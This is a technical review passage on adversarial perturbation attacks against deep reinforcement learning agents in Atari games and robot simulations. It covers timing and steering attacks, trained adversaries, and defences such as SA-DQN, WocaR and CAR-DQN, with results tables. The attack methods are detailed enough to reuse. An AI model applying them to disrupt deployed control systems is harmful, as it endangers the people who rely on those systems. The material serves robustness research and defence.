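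The return of a PPO agent that controlled a simulated two-legged robot depended heavily on the choice of attack. It was 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under the critic attack and 4,469 under maximal action difference, but only 914 under Robust Sarsa. Testing with only the first two attacks would have made the agent look robust.

### Choosing the moment

A wrong move costs little when the ball in Pong is far away. Kos and Song tested whether an attacker could perturb fewer frames, using an A3C agent and FGSM with ε = 0.001:

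- Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm, although it meant about 125 perturbations per game.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame.
- Perturbing only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was above 1.4 took about 120 perturbations per game and did far more harm than perturbing every tenth frame.

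Reused perturbations still work, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on the exact position of the ball in each frame. Reusing them also cuts the number of gradients the attacker computes by a factor of ten, though the attacker must still alter every frame.

A high estimate of future reward tells the attacker how much the agent has to lose, but not whether its next action matters. If the ball has already passed the opponent, for example, the estimate is high and no action can change the outcome of the point. Lin and colleagues instead measure how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

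$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a\mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a\mid s_t)$$

For DQN agents, the action probabilities π come from the softmax of the Q-values. The attacker computes c, the difference between the highest and lowest of these probabilities, which is 0.49 − 0.11 = 0.38 in the Pong example. The attacker perturbs the frame only if c is above a threshold, and then pushes the agent towards its least preferred action. In one Pong game, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score. Another at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up, and it missed the ball.

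The rule is a shortcut, because the best set of moments for a given number of perturbations is hard to find. A game of L steps has $2^L$ possible sets, and each perturbation changes what happens later. In five Atari games, the attack still lowered scores as much as attacking at every step did, while perturbing only 25% of the steps on average. Both attacks used a slower optimiser than FGSM.

Timed attacks did less well in later tests. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared both timing rules with FGSM on every frame. In Chopper Command, a DQN agent scored 3,556 without an attack, 401 under constant FGSM, 770 under Kos and Song's rule and 1,181 under the rule of Lin and colleagues. In Breakout, the corresponding scores were 356, 34, 31 and 58. He, Yu and colleagues attribute the timed attacks' weaker results to the difficulty of identifying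 the critical moments and setting a good threshold.

### Steering an agent to a chosen state

Because each action changes what happens next, an attacker can also try to lead the agent somewhere in particular. The "enchanting attack" of Lin and colleagues first trains a network to predict future frames of the game from a sequence of actions. The attacker then works as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 action sequences and predict the frame that each would lead to.
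2. Keep the 400 sequences that end closest to the target frame, sample new ones similar to them, and repeat.
3. Perturb the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Observe the result and plan again from there, in case the agent did something else.

To get targets that the agent could reach, Lin and colleagues saved the game, played random actions for a set number of steps and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and started the attack. An attack succeeded if the agent's final frame was within a fixed distance of the target frame.

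For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predicted frames were less accurate. Success at short distances may not mean much, because a state a few random moves away can look much like the one the agent would have reached anyway. The attack also chooses its target by appearance, but to minimise the agent's score, the attacker needs to know which states are bad for the agent.

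### The worst possible adversary

Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) to define the worst attack. An ordinary Markov decision process has states S, actions A, a reward R(s, a, s′), the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a discount γ. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) of all the observations the adversary may show the agent in state s. For an attack with an L-infinity bound of ε, B(s) is the box of half-width ε around s.

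At each step, the adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s). The agent chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. The adversary can't change the rewards or the rules of the environment. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always shows the same observation in the same state. FGSM satisfies this assumption if the policy is fixed and the input contains everything relevant about the state, because the same input then always produces the same perturbation.

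Against a fixed policy, the lowest return that any such adversary can cause satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The adversary chooses the observation that leads to the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, assuming it will keep attacking just as well later. Zhang and colleagues prove that if you start with any guess at the values and repeatedly update it using this minimum, the guess converges to the correct values. This method is practical only when there are few enough states to list.

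The Q-values that Pattanaik and colleagues use assume instead that the agent will act undisturbed after the current step. Suppose a robot can take a safe path, walk along a ledge or turn into a dead end. On the ledge it has to make one more decision, and a wrong one there costs 100 points. If the adversary can induce any of these actions, the values (without discounting) are as follows:

| First move | Return if the agent then acts undisturbed | Return if the attack continues |
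|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 10 | 10 |
| Ledge | 8 | −100 |
| Dead end | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who targets the action with the lowest Q-value sends the robot into the dead end, where the robot's return is 5. The optimal adversary sends the robot onto the ledge, which looks almost as good as the safe path, and then makes it step off. FGSM on the original loss might also send the robot onto the ledge, but only because the ledge's Q-value is closest to that of the safe path.

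The return under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the return under the worst attack. An agent that keeps 90% of its return under FGSM might keep almost none under a better attack with the same ε. No attack can do better than FGSM if the agent already gets the lowest possible score under FGSM, as Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent does in Pong.

### Training an adversary

To find the worst adversary without listing every state, an attacker can train another agent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use the fact that the fixed agent and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process from the adversary's point of view. The adversary's action is the observation ŝ that it shows. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state follows with probability

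$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\, p(s'\mid s,a).$$

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train such an adversary. Zhang and colleagues used PPO. At each step a neural network outputs a perturbation, which they clip so that the observation stays in B(s). They don't need the agent's weights or gradients, but they need to run the agent many times in its environment and see the rewards.

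They first tried the idea on an agent that moves through a small grid with traps and stores the best action for each cell in a table. The adversary could only shift the agent's observed position to a neighbouring cell. This still kept the agent from its goal and repeatedly sent it into a trap. Because this agent has no neural network, its weakness lies in the policy itself, which relies on observing the agent's exact position.

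Zhang and colleagues then attacked PPO agents that control simulated robots. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
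| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Under Robust Sarsa, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah nearly stopped moving. The trained adversary made them go backwards, which gives a negative return. Its advantage over Robust Sarsa was smaller on the other two robots, and on Walker2d it was well within the variation between episodes. For both attacks, Zhang and colleagues report the most damaging result from many settings, so a single attempt would often do less damage.

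These agents receive between 11 and 111 numbers at each step, whereas an adversary for an Atari agent would have to learn to output 28,224. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found this computationally intractable. They argue that the attacker doesn't need to search over images, because a perturbation affects the game only through the agent's action probabilities, and an Atari agent has at most 18 actions.

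Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, has two parts. The "director" is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to choose how the action probabilities should change, for example towards Down and away from Up. The "actor" isn't trained. It uses the target's weights to compute a perturbation that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always pushes as far as the perturbation budget allows, so this division doesn't rule out the most damaging attack. They report that PA-AD beat earlier attacks in a range of Atari games and robot simulations.

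The drawback is that the attacker needs the target's weights, which the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't require. Later papers also don't always keep the division. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that plan with learned models of their environment, describes a version of PA-AD whose trained policy outputs the perturbation directly. This version is closer to Zhang and colleagues' method, so PA-AD results from different papers may not be comparable.

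Researchers also use trained adversaries to test defences. In November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* froze a defended agent and trained a DQN to attack its observations.

### FGSM against trained attackers on Atari

He and colleagues think earlier attacks are weaker than they could be because each perturbation is chosen without regard to the ones before it. Their method, AAT, is a transformer, a type of network that predicts the next item in a sequence. It receives the recent states, actions and perturbations and outputs the next perturbation. They trained it on 40,000 recorded games in which other attacks, including FGSM, had perturbed the agent. They steer AAT towards the most harmful perturbations using an estimate of how much each one hurt the agent.

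They allowed each perturbation an L2 norm of 1.5. Spread evenly over an Atari input, that is about 0.009 per value, or a little over two brightness levels. With access to the target's weights, the attacks led to these average scores over ten runs:

| Game and agent | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, PPO | 21.0 | −19.6 | −10.1 | −19.9 |
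| Chopper Command, DQN | 3,556 | 401 | 789 | 409 |
| Chopper Command, PPO | 3,843 | 469 | 579 | 418 |
| Breakout, DQN | 356 | 34 | 46 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, PPO | 427 | 41 | 66 | 6.9 |

FGSM lowers scores nearly as much as AAT in Chopper Command and in Pong, where the score can hardly fall further. In Breakout, FGSM leaves the agents with about a tenth of their score, compared with about a fiftieth for AAT. However, He and colleagues describe their FGSM as computing gradients over multiple steps, so it may not be the one-step method.

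The gap between FGSM and AAT is much larger when the attacker can't see the target's weights and computes perturbations on a different network. In Pong, the DQN agent still scored 18.4 under FGSM, almost its normal score, but −18.3 under AAT. In Breakout, it scored 118 under FGSM and 28 under AAT. For three other games, He and colleagues list mostly identical averages for attackers with and without access to the weights. Such matches are very unlikely to be correct, so those results are poor evidence for either case.

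PA-AD was a weaker attack than FGSM in five of the six rows, although its formulation allows for the worst possible attack and FGSM's doesn't. A simple attack can beat a trained adversary that has learned poorly. The safest test is therefore to run several attacks on an agent and use the lowest return as the result.

He and colleagues say that AAT does more damage because its perturbations are linked over time, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt this. Against a fixed policy that responds only to its current input, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which some optimal strategy needs only the current state. Past perturbations can matter if the attacker alters only the newest of the four frames, because the agent's input then still includes the earlier altered ones. AAT's advantage could also come from its training data. When He and colleagues trained it only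 on games in which random attacks had reduced the agent's score by less than half, it barely harmed a DQN agent in Seaquest, lowering its score from 2,385 to 2,326.

### When a higher loss does less harm

In RoAd-RL, the benchmark Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, the lunar-lander DQN agent lost more of its return under FGSM than under PGD. This is surprising because PGD takes ten steps here and should normally find a perturbation with a higher loss.

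One possible reason is that PGD made smaller changes. Its steps are a tenth of ε by default, so an input changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If the sign flips for the last three steps, the input changes by only 0.7ε − 0.3ε = 0.4ε. FGSM changes all eight of the lander's inputs by the full ε.

But PGD could also do less harm when it does reach a higher loss. Suppose two perturbations change the Q-values of the Pong agent as follows:

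| | Up | Stay | Down | Loss | Move played | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | Up | 0 |
| Perturbation A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.20 | Stay | 0.2 |
| Perturbation B | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 | Down | 1.5 |

The actual harm depends on the Q-values of the clean frame, because the perturbation doesn't change the game. Perturbation A has twice the loss of B but does much less harm. An attack that maximises the loss selects A over B, and taking more steps only makes it better at finding perturbations like A. Once the agent has switched to Stay, raising the loss further doesn't change its move.

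The benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right, and it tested only one DQN agent on this task. PGD was the more harmful attack against the SAC agent, which controls the engines continuously. With continuous actions, raising the loss further can keep changing the thrust, so PGD's extra steps may still add damage after a DQN agent would have switched moves.

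## Can an agent be trained to withstand perturbed images?

Kos and Song tried the defence that Goodfellow and colleagues had used for classifiers. They continued training their Pong agent on frames perturbed with FGSM, and it then did better under attack. But they tested it with the same one-step attack. Classifiers trained on FGSM examples often resist a single step but fail against several smaller ones, so this test doesn't show how the agent would do against a stronger attack.

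Later in 2017 Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents on attacked frames in several Atari games. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method raised the score under attack in Pong from −21, the lowest possible score, to −5. Zhang and colleagues then used the method themselves, attacking half the frames during training, and tested the agents with ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255, or one brightness level. Their Pong agent scored −21 under attack. Without an attack it scored only 10.1, compared with 21 for an ordinary DQN agent. In BankHeist, the trained agent did worse than the ordinary agent both on clean frames (1,126 against 1,308) and under attack (9 against 56).

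The results were even worse for simulated robots. An ordinary PPO agent earned a return of 3,168 with the one-legged Hopper. Agents trained under attack hardly learned to move. One attacked on half its training steps earned 174 when tested without attacks, and one attacked on every training step earned 6.

### Why an agent is harder to protect than a classifier

An attack during training also changes the data an agent learns from, because the agent's actions affect which frames it sees next. A classifier's training images and labels, by contrast, don't depend on its predictions. If perturbed frames make a Pong agent miss the ball, it loses the point and sees few of the long rallies it needs to learn from.

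The agent's preferred action, which is used in place of the missing label, is also often bad early in training. An agent that learns to keep choosing that action when frames are perturbed becomes more consistent without playing any better.

With DQN, perturbed frames also distort the training targets. Behzadan and Munir used this effect to corrupt an agent deliberately, and a defender who fills the agent's memory with perturbed frames may accidentally do similar damage. Zhang and colleagues report that training on perturbed frames is often unstable.

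Another option is to train an agent and an adversary in turn, each against the latest version of the other. This works for some simulated robots, but Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimate that it takes about twice as much training as usual, because the adversary needs games of its own. On Atari frames, the adversary's task may be harder to learn than the game. One walking robot trained this way kept a high return under attack by jumping on one leg, which Liang and colleagues think may mean it had adapted to one particular attacker.

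### How much return can a perturbation cost?

Zhang and colleagues chose a different route: keep the game clean during training, and penalise the policy if its output changes when its input changes slightly. They justify this with a bound in the SA-MDP, their model of an agent whose observations an adversary alters. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the value of state s for policy π without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the worst adversary. Then

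$$\max_s \big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big\} \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which for a list of actions is half the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. If a perturbation shifts Up, Stay and Down from 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11 to 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11, the distance is 0.05. A policy whose probabilities never change within the permitted box loses no performance.

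The bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. The discounted return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200, and the bound improves on that only if no perturbation in any state shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.01. For a DQN agent, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so the bound is useless if a perturbation can change the action in even one state. The bound gives a reason to train for stable outputs, but not an estimate of how much return an agent will keep.

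A stable policy isn't always a good one, and Zhang and colleagues show with a small example how sharply the two aims can conflict. There are three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move on. In state 1 the agent earns 1 point for moving on. In states 2 and 3 it earns 1 point for staying. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time. With γ = 0.99, four policies have these values under the worst attack:

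| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, then stay (the usual optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the usual optimal policy has a value of 100 from every state. The adversary makes its every action wrong by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. The coin-tossing policy ignores the observation, so the adversary cannot affect it, and it earns a point half the time. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but here no deterministic policy matches the coin toss from all three states.

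The example also has no policy that is best from every state at once. A policy is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it always stays when it sees either of them. But the adversary can show such a policy state 2 when it is in state 1, so it stays there forever and earns nothing, whereas the coin toss would earn 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a different definition of "best", or policies that remember past observations, might avoid the problem.

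### Keeping the preferred action on top

For DQN, Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a penalty called SA-DQN, which they add to the ordinary training loss. Let a* be the action the agent prefers on the clean frame s. The penalty is

$$\mathcal R(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*} Q_\theta(\hat s,a) - Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*),\; -c \Big\},$$

where c is a small positive constant. The inner part searches the box for the frame on which some other action does best relative to a*. Suppose that the agent prefers Up, and that on the worst frame in the box Up scores 1.89 and Stay 1.91. The term is then 0.02, and training pushes it down. Once Up leads by at least c on every frame in the box, the term stays at −c and stops affecting the weights.

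The penalty treats the agent's own choice as the correct label, as the attack of Huang and colleagues does, so it helps if the agent already plays well. Later comparisons start from a fully trained agent and raise ε slowly from 0 to 1/255.

Searching the box exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the search in two ways. PGD looks for a bad frame but may miss the worst one, so training can underestimate the penalty. Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit with a looser set of constraints and computes an upper bound on the true maximum. Training then lowers this bound.

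Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound the Q-values. Suppose that two pixels, x₁ and x₂, can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.3 and 0.5, and that a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂. Its output must lie between 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the process repeats until it reaches the Q-values. The ranges are often too wide because the method treats units as independent even when they share inputs. If two units both compute 2x₁ − x₂ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. Zhang and colleagues used a variant that gives narrower ranges and takes a few times as long as running the network normally.

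In the game RoadRunner, the agent trained with convex relaxation withstood attack better than the agent trained with PGD. Under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255, the PGD-trained agent scored 20,402, down from 34,032 on clean frames. The agent trained with convex relaxation scored 44,732, about the same as on clean frames, and 50 steps of PGD lowered its score no more than ten did.

### What an action certificate guarantees

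Convex relaxation can also prove that an attack will fail. If the upper limit on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) is zero or less for every other action a, no frame in the box can make the agent prefer another action. The certificate covers every attack within the L-infinity bound, whereas a test with PGD covers only PGD. The certification rate is the share of frames during play for which this proof succeeds.

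If every frame of a game has a certificate, the attacker can't change any action, so the game runs as it would have without the attack and ends with the same score. Zhang and colleagues certified every frame of the Pong games they tested, though a game with a different starting position would need its own check. If some frames lack certificates, the lowest possible score is much harder to find. With two possible actions at each of twenty frames, someone would have to play out about a million games to find it.

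A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. The Pong agent trained with PGD kept its full score of 21 under attack even though its certification rate was zero, probably because the relaxation gives very loose limits for networks that weren't trained with it. A high rate doesn't prove skill either, since an agent that always pressed the same button would have a rate of 100%.

### Later defences

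RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, also computes limits with interval arithmetic, but uses them to build an adversarial version of the training loss.

Liang and colleagues objected that both methods treat each frame separately. An action may be safe from attack now and still lead to a place where a later attack is disastrous, like the ledge in the earlier example. Their method, WocaR, trains an extra network to estimate what each action is worth if the attack continues. If $A_{adv}(s')$ is the set of actions that some perturbation of the next frame could induce, the training target is

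$$r + \gamma \min_{a'\in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a').$$

Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions at this point. Liang and colleagues prove that repeated worst-case updates lead to the value under the worst possible attack. In practice, convex relaxation gives a set that may include actions no attacker could induce, so the estimate tends to be too low. The agent learns to prefer actions that have a high value both with and without an attack. The method needs no trained adversary and no extra games.

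WocaR also has a stability penalty, which weights each frame by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. The Pong position with Q-values of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5 would get a weight of 1.5. A position with the ball far away would get a much smaller weight. Lin and colleagues had used a similar gap to choose when to attack.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, examined whether the ordinary training loss leaves agents vulnerable. DQN minimises the average error of its Q-values over the frames it visits. A function can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in very small regions of the input space. If every frame has such a region within ε, an attacker can always use one. Li and colleagues construct an environment where this happens to an agent that plays almost perfectly on clean inputs.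 Their proof shows that such a Q-function exists, but not that training produces one. If the largest error is small, only a small share of the states in that environment have a harmful perturbation nearby.

Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the largest error in the box around each frame:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s_i',a') - Q_\theta(\hat s,a_i)\Big|, \qquad \alpha_i \propto e^{\text{error}_i/\lambda}.$$

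Here $\bar\theta$ is the older copy of the network weights that DQN uses to compute its targets. The next frame s′ is not perturbed, so the target is unaffected. The weights α make frames with larger errors count more. With λ = 1, two frames with errors of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

A test with different values of λ suggests that the search within the box matters more than this weighting. With equal weights for all frames, CAR-DQN still scored 20.7 in Pong and 1,316 in BankHeist under PGD. The weighting made a large difference only in RoadRunner, where CAR-DQN scored 48,230 at λ = 1 and 36,760 with equal weights.

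### Results in four Atari games

Li and colleagues compared the methods in the same set-up. The table gives average returns over 50 games, on clean frames and under ten-step PGD at three values of ε. All the defended agents were trained with convex relaxation at ε = 1/255. "Certified" is the certification rate at ε = 1/255.

| Game | Agent | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Certified |
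|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.8% |
| | WocaR | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 97.9% |
| | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.6% |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 99.8% |
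| | WocaR | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 99.2% |
| | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 | 99.1% |
| | RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,346 | 1,093 | 98.2% |
| | WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,323 | 1,094 | 98.7% |
| | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 | 97.4% |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
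| | SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 81.9% |
| | RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 99.4% |
| | WocaR | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 | 95.6% |
| | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76.0% |

Agents trained with any of the four defences score nearly as well on images perturbed by the amount used in training as they do on unperturbed images, while the standard agent loses almost its entire score. That amount is about four times ε = 0.001, the size at which Huang and colleagues saw many scores halve.

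The protection weakens when perturbations are larger than those used in training, and how fast depends on the game. SA-DQN has a certificate for every Pong frame at 1/255 but loses nearly every point at 5/255. In RoadRunner, all four agents lose about half their clean score or more at 5/255, and RADIAL does best. CAR-DQN has the highest RoadRunner scores on clean frames and at 1/255 but the lowest certification rate of the defended agents, so the rate doesn't reliably predict the score under a given attack. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare. For example, Zhang and colleagues had reported 47.5% for SA-DQN in RoadRunner.

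PGD isn't always the most harmful attack either. Li and colleagues also used MinBest, their name for the attack by Huang and colleagues that makes the agent's preferred action less likely. At 5/255, RADIAL scored 21.0 in Pong under PGD but only 4.9 under MinBest. In BankHeist, it scored 1,093 under PGD and 733 under MinBest.

An adversary trained to lower the whole game's score does more damage. Liang and colleagues attacked their agents with PA-AD, the method of Sun and colleagues, at ε = 3/255. These are the average returns over 50 games:

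| Agent | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, MinBest | BankHeist, PA-AD | Pong, MinBest | Pong, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,024 | 489 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 928 | 508 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| WocaR | 1,220 | 1,045 | 754 | 20.8 | 19.7 |

SA-DQN and RADIAL keep less than half their BankHeist score under PA-AD. WocaR keeps about 60%, as one would expect because its training accounts for later attacks. Li and colleagues did not test their Atari agents against a trained adversary, so CAR-DQN's scores at 3/255 and 5/255 may be too high. At 1/255, the certificates leave few frames in which an attacker could change the agent's action, except in RoadRunner.

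CAR-PPO, a version for simulated robots that receive numbers instead of images, was tested against trained adversaries. On the two-legged Walker2d, its score fell from 4,755 to 4,303 under the worst of six attacks, while the score of an agent trained with the SA penalty fell from 4,875 to 997. But CAR-PPO's result depends heavily on λ, which was set to 100. With λ = 10 or λ = 1,000, its worst-case score was only 1,098 or 1,362, respectively. Someone training a new agent can't know in advance which setting will work well.

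### Does robustness cost clean return?

Li and colleagues dispute what the three-state example seems to imply, that an agent must give up some ordinary skill to be safe. In that example, the adversary can swap states with different best actions. Li and colleagues consider an adversary who can perturb a state only into another with the same best action. They prove that the policy that is optimal without an attack is then also optimal under attack, so an ideal agent would face no trade-off.

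Whether an agent can be trained to withstand perturbed images depends on how often the condition holds. Li and colleagues prove that it can fail only within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the optimal Q-values jump, and they argue that such states are rare in complex tasks. This is plausible for small perturbations of Atari frames. Moving the ball by a pixel usually changes some brightness values by far more than 5/255, so the box around one real frame seldom contains another, and a good enough player could almost always work out the true position. It is less plausible for a car that navigates by satellite, because two positions that call for different turns may be closer together than the signal's error.

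The Atari results fit the theory, since CAR-DQN matches or beats the standard agent on clean frames in three of the four games and is 0.7 crossings behind in Freeway. However, the defended agents started from a standard agent trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million, and this extra training may explain some of their higher clean scores.

In December 2025 several of the same researchers reported in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) that the theoretical agreement often fails in practice. They trained simulated robots against the strongest adversary they could compute and compared them with ordinary PPO agents. The table also includes BAR-PPO, their proposed remedy. "Worst" is the lowest average return under six attacks.

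| Robot | PPO, clean | PPO, worst | Strongest adversary, clean | Strongest adversary, worst | BAR-PPO, clean | BAR-PPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the clean return by between 32% and 72%. The proposed explanation is that both kinds of training have the same ideal solution but rarely reach it, because they follow the gradient and stop wherever no small change to the policy helps. A strong adversary sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy. Many routes to a good policy pass through fragile ones, so training gets stuck at policies that are robust but mediocre. In an example with two states, about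 a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution.

BAR-PPO mixes ordinary PPO training with training against a weaker adversary, one that makes the agent's action probabilities change as much as possible without regard to the return. It kept at least 93% of the PPO agents' clean return on every robot and did better under the worst attack than the agents trained against the strongest adversary. The large loss of clean return therefore came from the training method, not from robustness itself. These robots receive far fewer inputs than an Atari agent, so the results don't establish how large the loss would be with images.

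*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) addresses the same difficulty. It proposes limiting the attacks during training so that the agent can still earn reward while under attack. An agent that fails whatever it does gets no signal about which actions are better, as the results for the Hopper agents attacked at every step suggest.

### Changes outside the box

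All these defences prepare an agent for one kind of change, in which every pixel's value may change, but only slightly. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, instead shifted or rotated the picture slightly, blurred it, altered its brightness and contrast, added compression artefacts, or tilted the perspective. An attacker can make these changes without a gradient or access to the agent's network, and can apply the same change to every frame.

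In Pong, shifting the image by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other lowered an ordinarily trained agent's score to −21.0, and rotating it by 3 degrees lowered the score to −20.6. A perturbation computed from the agent's network, using a slow search for the smallest change that alters its action, lowered it to −20.8. Korkmaz measured how different the frames looked using a distance that is based on an image network's activations and agrees well with human judgement. The rotated frames were 0.10 from the originals and the computed ones 0.61, so the rotation was less noticeable by this measure.

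Korkmaz then tested SA-DQN agents and found them more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these changes. The agents' certificates don't cover such changes, because shifting a picture by one pixel changes the values along every edge by much more than 1/255. It is more surprising that the training made the agents more vulnerable instead of having no effect. Part of the weakness may be poor generalisation, since neither kind of agent had trained on shifted or rotated frames. Adding such frames to the training would be an obvious thing to try, but it would again protect the agent only against the changes its designers had thought of.

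*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) goes further beyond small pixel noise by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic frames that show a different situation from the true one. If the attacker can replace a frame with a believable picture of another state, the argument that an agent can become robust without performing worse no longer holds, because the same picture can then require opposite actions, as in the three-state example.

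## How far do the results carry to robots and to attackers who cannot edit every pixel?

The attack of Huang and colleagues on Atari agents assumes a powerful attacker, who must be able to do three things:

- read the agent's weights, or train a similar policy and rely on transfer;
- change the numbers that reach the network after the game or camera has produced the picture;
- compute a new gradient for each frame before the agent acts on it.

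Someone with that much control over the agent's computer could often just replace its actions. The attack is a greater practical threat if it still works without one or more of these abilities.

### Changes smaller than one grey level

Saving a picture in 8 bits rounds each value to the nearest step of 1/255, which erases any change smaller than half a step, about 0.002. The perturbation with ε = 0.001 that halved many Atari scores changes each value by only a quarter of a step. For example, FGSM changes a pixel with brightness 100 (on the scale from 0 to 255) to 100.255 or 99.745, and rounding returns it to 100. Rounding restores all 28,224 inputs in this way, which removes the entire perturbation.

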